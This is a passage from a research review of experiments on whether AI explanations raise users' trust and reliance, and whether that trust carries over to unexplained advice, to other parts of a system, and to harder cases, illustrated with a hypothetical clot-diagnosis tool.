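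Logic questions have some of the same advantage. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer were correct 62.5% of the time when it was right and 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Total accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. The idea that explanations help people check the AI's answers predicts this result. Neither persuasion nor a competence signal can easily explain why students corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

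The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 after they saw the AI's answer, and the explanation raised it to 3.81.

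Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal argument is easier to compare with a verbal problem than with a picture, so checking would take less effort for the logic questions. However, the two kinds of task also used different AI models, and each condition in the logic experiment had only 20 people. Explanations written by human experts raised accuracy on the logic questions only to 55.5%, so a shared verbal format is not enough by itself.

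Kim and colleagues' data also suggest that participants checked the explanations to some extent. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose naturally in answers to three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

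Sources helped partly because some people opened them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link.

### What people think of the system

Spillover depends on what users come to believe about the system, and researchers in three recent experiments asked them about those beliefs. For the first, reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw how much each feature of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down, and the rest saw only its answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. Over twelve cars, participants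 switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the result. The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the paths by which perceived transparency might affect how many times people switched to a wrong answer. Each path's contribution is the product of the coefficients along it.

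| Path from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through seeing the AI as responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

According to this model, transparency directly helps people resist wrong advice, as the checking account predicts. It also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and these two effects outweigh the benefit. If the model is right, both accounts are partly true, and the harmful effects are the ones that could spill over to unexplained decisions.

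But the experiment gives only weak support for the claim that explanations cause any of this. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but participants rated for themselves how transparent the AI felt. Someone who likes the AI may rate it highly on everything, and the ratings of transparency and competence correlated at 0.77. The direct benefit appears only after the model adjusts for the other two ratings. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches.

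The correlation between receiving explanations and trusting the AI's competence was 0.097. In a sample of 200, it would need to be about 0.14 to be statistically significant. Explanations made the AI seem modestly more transparent, with a path coefficient of 0.192. Multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives a very small effect on wrong switches, about 0.03.

Matschak and colleagues gave each participant only one version of the AI to avoid "carryover, learning, and contrast effects" from mixing explained and unexplained advice. Spillover is a form of carryover, so their design cannot measure it.

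Hunsicker and colleagues found no sign that explanations improved people's opinion of the system. Their 218 participants rated how well six applicants suited a job, after seeing each one's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grades and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, one chart showed that an applicant's grades had greatly lowered their score, although their CV showed above-average grades.

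Participants who saw a chart stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not, although the researchers had expected the charts to help people notice such scores. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between having charts and the distance from the inaccurate score, and came from an exploratory analysis. The charts made little difference for accurate scores.

The charts raised people's ratings of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Yet ratings of trust and competence hardly differed between the groups, with correlations of −0.04 for both. The explanations therefore led people to give more weight to wrong scores without improving their opinion of the algorithm. That effect is closer to persuasion about the individual case than to a signal that the algorithm is competent. A better opinion of the system could still have affected their ratings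 of applicants without showing up in the questionnaire.

The third experiment, reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), tested hospital staff on a task from their own work. Sixteen nurses and ward managers accepted or declined suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person saw six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their confidence and answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly either.

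Eye-tracking glasses did show a change in where participants looked when the suggestions came with reasons. The median share of time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan, where participants could have checked whether a suggestion made sense, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A simpler explanation is that there was more text to read. But participants would have had to look at the plan to confirm a reason such as "reduction of overstaffing", so careful checking would not explain why they spent a smaller share of their time on it.

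With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in acceptance or trust. It also did not sort the suggestions into good and bad ones, so similar acceptance rates do not prove that people's decisions were equally good.

None of these three experiments found a significant direct effect of explanations on trust in the system, though the two larger ones cannot rule out a small effect, perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation. There is much stronger evidence that explanations make people follow the explained advice more. Many of the studies cited to show that explanations "increase trust" measured agreement with explained answers, so the first step towards spillover, that explanations raise trust in the system, is less well supported than that phrase implies.

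### The cost of checking

The amount of work that checking requires accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies.

| Study | What it takes to spot the error | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, harder mazes | Comparing the explanation with the maze | People follow it less |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Following a written argument about a written problem | People correct it more often |
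| Kim and colleagues, contradictory explanations | Noticing that two statements conflict | People agree less than with consistent explanations |
| Kim and colleagues, all explanations without sources | Usually, knowing the facts or looking them up | People agree slightly more |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Comparing five bars with a CV | People stay closer to it |

People often catch an error that is visible in the explanation or next to it on the screen, but they tend to accept a fluent explanation when finding the error takes outside knowledge. The same person may do both within a few minutes. The checking and competence-signal accounts can therefore both be right, since people may check when they can do so easily and use a rule of thumb when checking takes too much work.

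Hunsicker and colleagues' result fits less well, since comparing five bars with a CV is not hard. But the participants already had the CV and could judge the score against it directly, so the chart saved them no work, which explains why it did not help. The chart also did harm, and this suggests that it persuaded people as well.

Incentives probably matter as well. Cohen and colleagues paid for every correct answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced over-reliance. A doctor has far more at stake than someone in an online experiment, but she also has less time. Neither study shows whether the stakes or the lack of time would matter more in an emergency department.

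Explanations do least to encourage checking when a tool gives them only for easy cases. The doctor can judge a routine patient almost as quickly as she can check the tool's reasons, much like the participants who were given easy mazes. The advice for these patients is also usually right, so if she starts accepting it out of habit, she will rarely make a mistake.

When a hard case comes without an explanation, a user can check the advice only by working through the whole case herself. She may follow the tool just to avoid that effort, even if it has never explained anything. Heavy reliance on unexplained advice in hard cases is therefore not, by itself, evidence of spillover.

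## Whether trust lasts once the explanation is gone

Even if explanations raise trust in a system, that trust spills over to unexplained decisions only if it lasts once the explanations are gone. In the most relevant experiments, people first see an explanation and then make decisions without one.

### Telling people why a system makes mistakes

An early example is *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003). In three studies, students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who had this explanation also relied on the aid more.

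People relied on the aid more even when their trust was unwarranted. An explanation that prevents unfair distrust of a good aid can also prevent justified distrust of a bad one.

The result shows that an explanation can affect later decisions, but this explanation was unusual. It described why the aid errs, so it applied to every later slide. The clot tool's equivalent would be a note that it sometimes confuses chest infections with clots because both can raise the heart rate. A reason such as "No recent surgery" applies only to the patient being assessed. The students' explanation also worked by excusing mistakes they had seen, whereas the clot tool's reasons mostly accompany correct advice.

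### Beliefs that outlast the AI

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested the more common kind of explanation, which shows how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. They then removed the AI and measured what effects remained.

In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Each player could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower, ending up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. Investing therefore paid off on average only when the chance of repayment was above one half. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already chosen whether to repay. Players saw ten traits of each borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable the borrower was.

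Players first judged ten borrowers on their own. They then made twenty decisions with an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw coloured bars showing how far each trait had pushed it up or down. Everyone then judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. Players didn't learn the results until the end.

The bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment and patience counted in its favour. After the AI was gone, players who had seen the bars gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start, and patience 59% more. Players who had seen only predictions did not significantly change how they weighed any trait.

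The lasting change made their decisions worse. The table shows how often players made the choice that earned them more.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explained group was 5.6 percentage points behind the other group while it had the AI and 6.2 points behind in the ten decisions afterwards, so the harm did not fade. Most of it came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, the explained group overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the other group. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so the explained group was in effect counting it twice. After the AI was removed, the explained group still invested with fewer of these borrowers, 44.7% compared with 54.7%.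 The two groups treated all other borrowers almost identically.

The explanations changed what players believed about borrowers without improving their opinion of the AI. Players expected it to be right about 71% of the time whether or not they saw explanations, and those who saw them gave its predictions 27% less weight. Beliefs about the world can therefore spill over even when trust in the system stays the same or falls.

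### Which beliefs last

The explanations had a lasting effect only where they matched what players already thought. At the start, players gave more weight to agreeableness than to any other trait, but the bars showed that it had almost no effect on the prediction. Players cut its weight by 45% while they could see the bars, then went back to their original view once the bars were gone.

This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's existing beliefs and discount information that doesn't. Bauer and colleagues tested for it directly in a second study with 153 property professionals, who estimated the price per square metre of German flats. The flats differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green. The professionals first stated how much they thought each feature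 raised or lowered the price. They then priced eight more flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and each feature's contribution in euros. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again without help.

Those who had seen explanations changed their beliefs by an average of €299 per feature. The other two groups changed theirs by about €165, so seeing the AI's predictions alone made no difference. To measure how far the explanations pulled people towards the AI's view, the researchers modelled each later belief as a weighted average:

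later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation.

People who saw explanations shifted about 0.25 of the weight from their earlier belief to the explanation. For example, suppose two agents think a balcony adds €200 per square metre, and one of them sees explanations that put it at €600. Her estimate should end up about 0.25 × (600 − 200) = €100 per square metre higher than her colleague's.

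The explanations matched the professionals' beliefs about the direction of a feature's effect in about half the cases. In those cases, the professionals' later beliefs moved roughly 50% closer to the explanation than they did when the two conflicted. Agreement made no difference for beliefs held with little confidence, so the bias must have come from beliefs held more confidently. Experienced doctors have many confident beliefs, so an explanation may strengthen their mistaken habits more easily than it corrects them.

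In the last task, each professional priced one flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. They had no AI help and had seen no explanations for flats there, but the beliefs they had adjusted for Frankfurt and Cologne still affected their estimates. A doctor could make the same kind of mistake with the clot tool. If she often reads "normal heart rate" as a reason for "clot unlikely", she may find a normal rate reassuring even in a patient who takes beta blockers, which slow the heart and can hide the fast heart rate that would warn of a clot.

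This kind of carry-over could be mistaken for trust spillover in an experiment that measured agreement rate. A doctor who has learned to weigh symptoms the way the tool does will more often reach its answer by herself, so her agreement rate on unexplained cases will rise even if she trusts the tool no more than before. The switch rate avoids most of this problem, but not all, because the cases on which she and the tool still disagree may differ from the ones on which they disagreed before.

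### Explanations triggered by low trust

*Adjust for Trust* measures trust in the system from one decision to the next. After learning the correct answer to each problem, participants rated their trust in the AI assistant. These ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often participants switched to the assistant's answer on the next problem. Higher trust also went with more over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90).

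These figures suggest that trust lasts at least until the next decision, but in the science version that was only about half a minute, since 30 problems took about 15 minutes. The correlation does not show that an explanation produced the trust. Some of it may reflect stable differences between people, since someone who tends to trust machines will give high ratings and switch often throughout.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant change its behaviour when a participant's last rating was low (0 to 4) or high (9 or 10). They compared the decisions that followed with those made after ratings in the same ranges in a group whose assistant never changed.

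| Trust | What the assistant added | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An explanation supporting its answer | Under-reliance 13–31% lower, accuracy 10–19% higher |
| High | A counter-explanation, with reasons its answer might be wrong | Over-reliance 10–23% lower, accuracy 8–20% higher |
| Low | A ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the answer | No clear benefit |
| High | A ten-second pause after the answer | Less over-reliance, higher accuracy |

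Giving the same participants both kinds of explanation, each at the appropriate moments, worked better than giving either kind alone. This adaptive approach also worked when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the simulated assistant. When trust was low, participants rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time with the adaptive approach and 65.1% without it. When trust was high, they accepted wrong advice 42.4% of the time with it and 56.4% without it.

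The explanations may not be the only reason for the improvement. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, to encourage them to read it. A pause after the advice reduced over-reliance even without an explanation, but nobody tested whether such a pause would also help when trust was low.

The samples were small too, with 20 or 30 people per condition, and many people made few decisions while their trust was very low or very high. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated results for each person and kept only people with at least three relevant decisions, most conditions had fewer than ten people left.

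The group that saw a supporting explanation every time may be the most informative comparison for how long trust lasts. These participants did not get the same benefits, and their accuracy on the diagnoses fell. On science questions with a well-calibrated assistant, they rejected right advice more often at low-trust moments than people who never saw an explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that participants had by then seen too many misleading explanations to believe new ones. The assistant was wrong 29% of the time, and it gave supporting explanations for its wrong answers as readily as for its right ones. If Srinivasan and Thomason are right, past explanations affect how people treat later advice, but in this case they made people trust it less.

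None of this isolates spillover, because each participant's own trust determined which advice came without an explanation. The paper does not link to a public dataset, but the original records could be used to answer part of the question. The adaptive group and the group without explanations are treated the same until a participant's trust rating first drops to 4 or below, so at that point chance alone determines who sees an explanation. Comparing the next trust rating in the two groups would show whether one explanation had raised trust in the assistant as a whole.

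The decision after that would be harder to interpret, because participants in the adaptive group get unexplained advice only if their trust has recovered to at least 5. If explanations help trust recover, the people who recover will include some who would otherwise have stayed distrustful, and they may be more reluctant to follow advice. Comparing people who recovered with explanations to people who recovered without them could therefore make spillover look smaller than it is.

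### First impressions

If trust is slow to change, the order in which people see a system's good and bad advice should matter. A new user of a tool that explains only some of its decisions will probably see explained cases first, because there are often more of them. If those cases are also the easy ones, the user's first impression of the tool will be good.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with 116 people, some of whom had studied insects at university. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated AI and a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that supposedly led to the label. The labels were right for 19 photographs and wrong for 21. Half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after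 every five photographs.

People with training who saw the wrong labels first had lower average trust than every other group. Much of that difference could come from averaging the eight ratings rather than from a lasting bad impression. Someone who simply tracked the share of right labels so far would average about 80% across the ratings if the right labels came first, and about 17% if the wrong ones did, even though both would finish at 47.5%.

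How much people's trust changed is better evidence. The same unbiased observer would move about as far in either order, falling from 100% to 47.5% or rising from 0% to 47.5%. In the experiment, trained people who saw the right labels first changed their trust significantly more than those who saw the wrong ones first, so a bad start seems to have been harder to undo than a good one.

People without training kept trusting the system in either order, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to these participants' inability to spot the errors. This may matter more for spillover than the result for trained people. A doctor judging a hard case without an explanation may be no better at noticing a mistake than a novice looking at an unfamiliar butterfly. Her good first impression of the system would then last because she would see nothing to contradict it.

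The experiment had an explanation for every photograph, so it cannot show what happens when explanations stop. It measured trust by rating, while a follow-up by Nourani and other colleagues, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), looked at reliance as well. People who saw the system do well early on relied on it too much and made more mistakes when they had to decide for themselves, while those who saw errors early underestimated the system.

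*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) found a much smaller effect than earlier work did. It studied people who help debug an AI by correcting its explanations. Within a single session, order had only a small effect on the quality of their corrections and on how often they agreed with the model. The effect did not carry over to a second session, which participants began believing that developers had updated the model.

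The different tasks may explain the disagreement. Someone whose job is to find faults in each explanation has to read it closely, so a general impression of the system has less influence. A doctor reading advice between patients is probably more like the people in the 2021 experiment. Believing that the model had changed may also have led participants to judge it afresh, although hospital software is updated too, often without its users noticing.

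### How long an effect could last

People also revise their trust after every result they see. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory test with an automated aid and rated their trust after each round. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure also lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, and perhaps when they would have been right without the aid. A single visible mistake on an unexplained case could therefore undo the trust built by several good explanations.

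One of the formulas that Srinivasan and Thomason used to estimate trust shows how quickly such goodwill could disappear:

new trust = r × latest result + (1 − r) × old trust.

The latest result is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r is the weight given to that result. If a good explanation adds a little extra trust, a fraction (1 − r)^k of it remains after k more results. When r is 0.1, 35% remains after ten cases and 12% after twenty. When r is 0.3, less than 3% remains after ten. The formula is only a rough guide, since its estimates correlated at 0.43 with new participants' ratings, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. It also weights successes and failures equally, contrary to the memory experiment.

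The formula changes trust only when the user learns whether the AI was right. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* found out after every problem, but Srinivasan and Thomason point out that people outside the laboratory usually don't. In an emergency department, a patient flagged "clot likely" will probably have a scan, so the doctor soon learns whether the tool was right. A patient flagged "clot unlikely" may go home, and if the tool was wrong, a different hospital may find the clot. The doctor would rarely see "clot unlikely" advice contradicted, so trust based on it could last much longer than in an experiment.

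The evidence on how long trust lasts covers only minutes. Trust usually carries over to the next decision, and beliefs that an explanation has confirmed can last for at least ten more decisions without the AI. But none of these experiments removed the reasons for individual answers, kept the AI's advice, and then measured whether people still followed it more. Dzindolet and colleagues came closest, but their explanation remained relevant to every later case. Trust could plausibly outlast an ordinary explanation by a few cases, but the experiments have not shown this.

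## Whether trust extends to other parts of a system and to harder cases

Trust that carries over to the next case may still be limited to cases of the same kind. A doctor who trusts the clot tool on routine patients might reserve judgement about a patient with cancer and lung disease. To extend to that patient, the doctor's trust has to spread from the part of the tool that gives reasons to the part that doesn't, and from easy cases to hard ones. Researchers have studied both kinds of spread, but they have nearly always varied how well a system performs and rarely whether it explains itself.

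### One trust level for several aids

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system (system-wide trust) rather than judge each aid on its own record (component-specific trust).

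Suppose one aid is always right and another is right 70% of the time. Someone who judges them only as a group will trust both at 85%, underrating the good aid by 15 points and overrating the bad one by 15. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, she will trust them all at about 96%, underrating the good aids by only 4 points but overrating the bad one by 26. Spillover from explained to unexplained advice would resemble this overrating, with people trusting a smaller, weaker part of the system too much because a larger part is reliable.

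Later experiments added more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were right 70% or 100% of the time. Telling participants about the aids and giving them feedback improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still mostly followed the system-wide pattern. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, and the single 70% aid was enough to reduce people's dependence on the seven perfect ones. Their dependence fell more when that aid's errors were false alarms than when it missed real failures. For the clot tool, a false alarm would be a "clot likely" result that a scan then contradicts, and this is also the kind of error a doctor is most likely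 to find out about.

These experiments mainly show that a bad aid lowers trust in good ones. They do not prove that a good aid raises trust in a bad one, although complete pooling would imply both. People may react more strongly to failures than to successes, as they did in the memory experiment described earlier, in which case a bad aid could lower trust in a good one without the reverse happening. A direct test would compare trust in a 70% aid beside a perfect aid with trust in a 70% aid beside another 70% aid.

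System-wide trust does not always occur. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the earlier work, including an experiment by Rice and Geels that also found system-wide trust. The main exceptions are two 1990s studies by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. When one subsystem occasionally failed, trust in it could change without affecting trust in the others.

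Lee and Moray's participants came back over several days, whereas most later experiments lasted a single session. Lopez and colleagues count only three multi-day studies, all among the few that found component-specific trust. A doctor who uses a tool for months may also learn to tell its parts apart. But many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, and doctors in an emergency department face both.

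Making the parts of a system look different has not stopped an unreliable one from affecting people's trust in the rest. In one of the reviewed studies, this happened with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. In another, feedback on each component stopped people from trusting all of them equally, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the others.

### Separate voices for separate parts

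Lopez and colleagues tried giving each part of a system its own identity. They had 82 students use a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms. The students could move the sliders themselves or delegate each room to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, while the rest had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room worked only 60% of the time.

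Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

After the failures in the living room, trust in the other rooms stayed almost unchanged with four voices. It rose a great deal with one voice, although one would have expected a fall based on the gauge experiments.

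Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because a fault in one part coincided with changes in the others. It looks more like a contrast effect, in which a good part seems better next to a bad one. They also consider a simpler explanation, that students with one voice may just have been learning how reliable the other rooms were, since they had delegated each room on only about four of the first 12 trials. That does not explain why students with four voices didn't learn the same thing.

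The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students delegated. Everyone used the living-room automation less after it began to fail, whichever version they had. The voices therefore affected what students said about the parts more clearly than how they used them.

If contrast is the right interpretation, it could work against spillover in a partially explained tool, because advice without reasons might look worse beside well-explained advice than it would alone. Lopez and colleagues point out that users infer how a system is divided from what they can see of it, so whether a doctor notices two parts depends on the interface. A hybrid of rules and a black box usually has one name and one screen, so she may not realise that a different model produced the unexplained advice unless she infers it from the missing reasons.

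### Beliefs that follow the user to a new task

A general-purpose chatbot has one name and one voice for everything it does, which should encourage people to form a single impression of it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials of each of three unrelated tasks with the same simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to delegate, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

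People carried part of their estimate from one task into the next. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's began the next about 3 points higher. Part of that link could reflect stable differences between people, since some will rate any machine highly. The statistical model partly adjusts for these differences, and without the adjustment the figure is about 4 points. Better evidence comes from the order of the tasks, which the researchers randomised. The assistant's accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting estimates for the next one, apparently through the beliefs it had given them.

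It seems too strict to treat any carryover as a departure from rationality, as Biswas and colleagues do. Someone who has watched an assistant fail at grammar has learned something about the assistant, and a doctor who has watched a tool handle easy patients well has some evidence about how it will do on hard ones. The doctor makes a mistake if she gives this evidence too much weight.

The effect on behaviour would be modest. If two people's estimates differed by 40 points at the end of one task, they would start the next about 12 points apart. By the study's estimate of how belief affects delegation, that gap would raise the chance of delegating from 50% to about 55%. The gap would also take a while to close, because participants revised their estimates after each result only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would require.

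In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found stronger signs of a single impression. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had roughly matched the AIs and the other people for skill in each topic.

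Participants expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. For example, after the first round of feedback, those assigned a weak AI lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four topics, although their estimates for maths and video games were already too low. By the last round, their estimates still varied less across topics than the AI's real scores, and they seemed to be anchoring on its overall average.

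In that pattern, people overrate an AI where it is weakest, so it comes closer than the gauge experiments to a good part raising trust in a poor one. High starting expectations could account for some of it. Without any feedback, participants expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for another person, and people who start too high and adjust slowly will overrate weak topics for a while even without spillover. Participants also took some account of the differences between topics, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their later estimates better than a model with only one. Any spread of trust was across four topics, none of which was simply a harder version of another.

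A shared impression matters more when the system is more uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 20% of her walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under her feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate an average of only 6, she should refuse the bridge even though its average span looks safe. If she could see the spans, she could use the short ones and avoid the rest. Component-specific trust can similarly help a user decide which parts of a system to rely on. The argument is purely theoretical, but it shows why even an accurate overall level of trust can be a poor guide to a particular case.

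### From easy tasks to hard ones

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested directly whether trust spreads between tasks of different difficulty. They ran two experiments with 32 people. In one, a real robot picked up household objects and moved around a room. In the other, a self-driving car parked and negotiated junctions in virtual reality. Participants first sorted the tasks into easy and hard. They then watched two tasks of one kind, and the machine either succeeded at both or failed at both. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted it to do three other tasks.

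Trust spread mostly between similar tasks. After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it to do another task of the same category differed from their trust in it to do the task they had seen by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. Watching the robot also changed trust in the other category, but by less.

Soh and colleagues conclude that success on hard tasks carries over to easy ones more readily than the reverse. Among people who had watched the car succeed at a hard task, trust in it for easier tasks differed from trust in it for the observed task by an average of 1.25 points. Among those who had watched it succeed at an easy task, the average gap for harder tasks was 2.43 points. The researchers report the same pattern for the household robot, although the paper's text appears to attach the two averages (0.5 and 2.0)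 to the wrong groups. Failures seemed to spread in the other direction, from easy tasks to hard ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

This counts against spillover in the usual partially explained system, where the doctor sees the tool succeed on easy patients and has to decide about hard ones. But the evidence is limited, since each comparison involved only about 16 people. The measure is also the gap between trust ratings for easy and hard tasks, and people probably trusted the machine less on hard tasks to begin with. A large gap after an easy success therefore doesn't prove that trust in hard tasks failed to rise. For example, if the success raised trust in the easy task from 5 to 6.5 and trust in a hard one from 2.5 to 4, the gap would still be 2.5.

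### A model of how trust spreads

Soh and colleagues also built a three-step mathematical model of this process using a Gaussian process, a standard method for learning about many related quantities at once.

1. Each task has a hidden score. A bell-curve function turns the score into trust, the believed chance of success, so a score of 0 means 50%.
2. Each pair of tasks has a similarity k, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the tasks become less alike. The model learns these similarities from short descriptions such as "pick and place a lemon".
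3. When the robot succeeds at one task, that task's score rises. The score of every other task rises by k times as much.

For example, if every score starts at 0 and the model's two measures of uncertainty (the spread of the scores and the noise in each result) are both 1, one success raises the observed task's score by 0.56.

| Similarity to the observed task | Rise in score | Trust before | Trust after |
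|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same task) | 0.56 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 50% | 52% |

In this basic model, trust spreads equally in both directions between an easy task and a hard one, because their similarity is the same either way. The model therefore cannot reproduce the asymmetry that Soh and colleagues report.

Trust can spread unevenly between easy and hard tasks when people start with different expectations of them. Suppose the easy task starts at a score of 1 (76% trust) and the hard task at −1 (24%), with a similarity of 0.9 between them. A success on the hard task then raises trust in the easy one from 76% to 92%, while a success on the easy task raises trust in the hard one only from 24% to 29%. The easy success was expected, so it carried little information. On this account, the asymmetry is sensible, and it still allows a little spillover to hard cases.

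Soh and colleagues added such expectations to their model in two ways. One version learned a starting score for each task, and the other was seeded with imaginary past successes and failures. The seeded version predicted new people's ratings better than the basic version did. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.161 for the household robot and 0.176 for the car, compared with 0.175 and 0.208. A model with one trust level for the whole machine had errors of 0.182 and 0.208. This is modest evidence against purely system-wide trust, at least for robots whose tasks differ as visibly as parking and merging.

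### What people infer from one right or wrong answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same kind of inference on a much larger scale. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic.

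For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. The researchers warn that this pattern does not hold everywhere.

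These results fit Soh and colleagues' asymmetry and make strong spillover from a single easy case look unlikely. But a doctor sees dozens of easy cases in a week. Each participant's estimate in the study followed only one other answer, so the study cannot show whether many small revisions add up.

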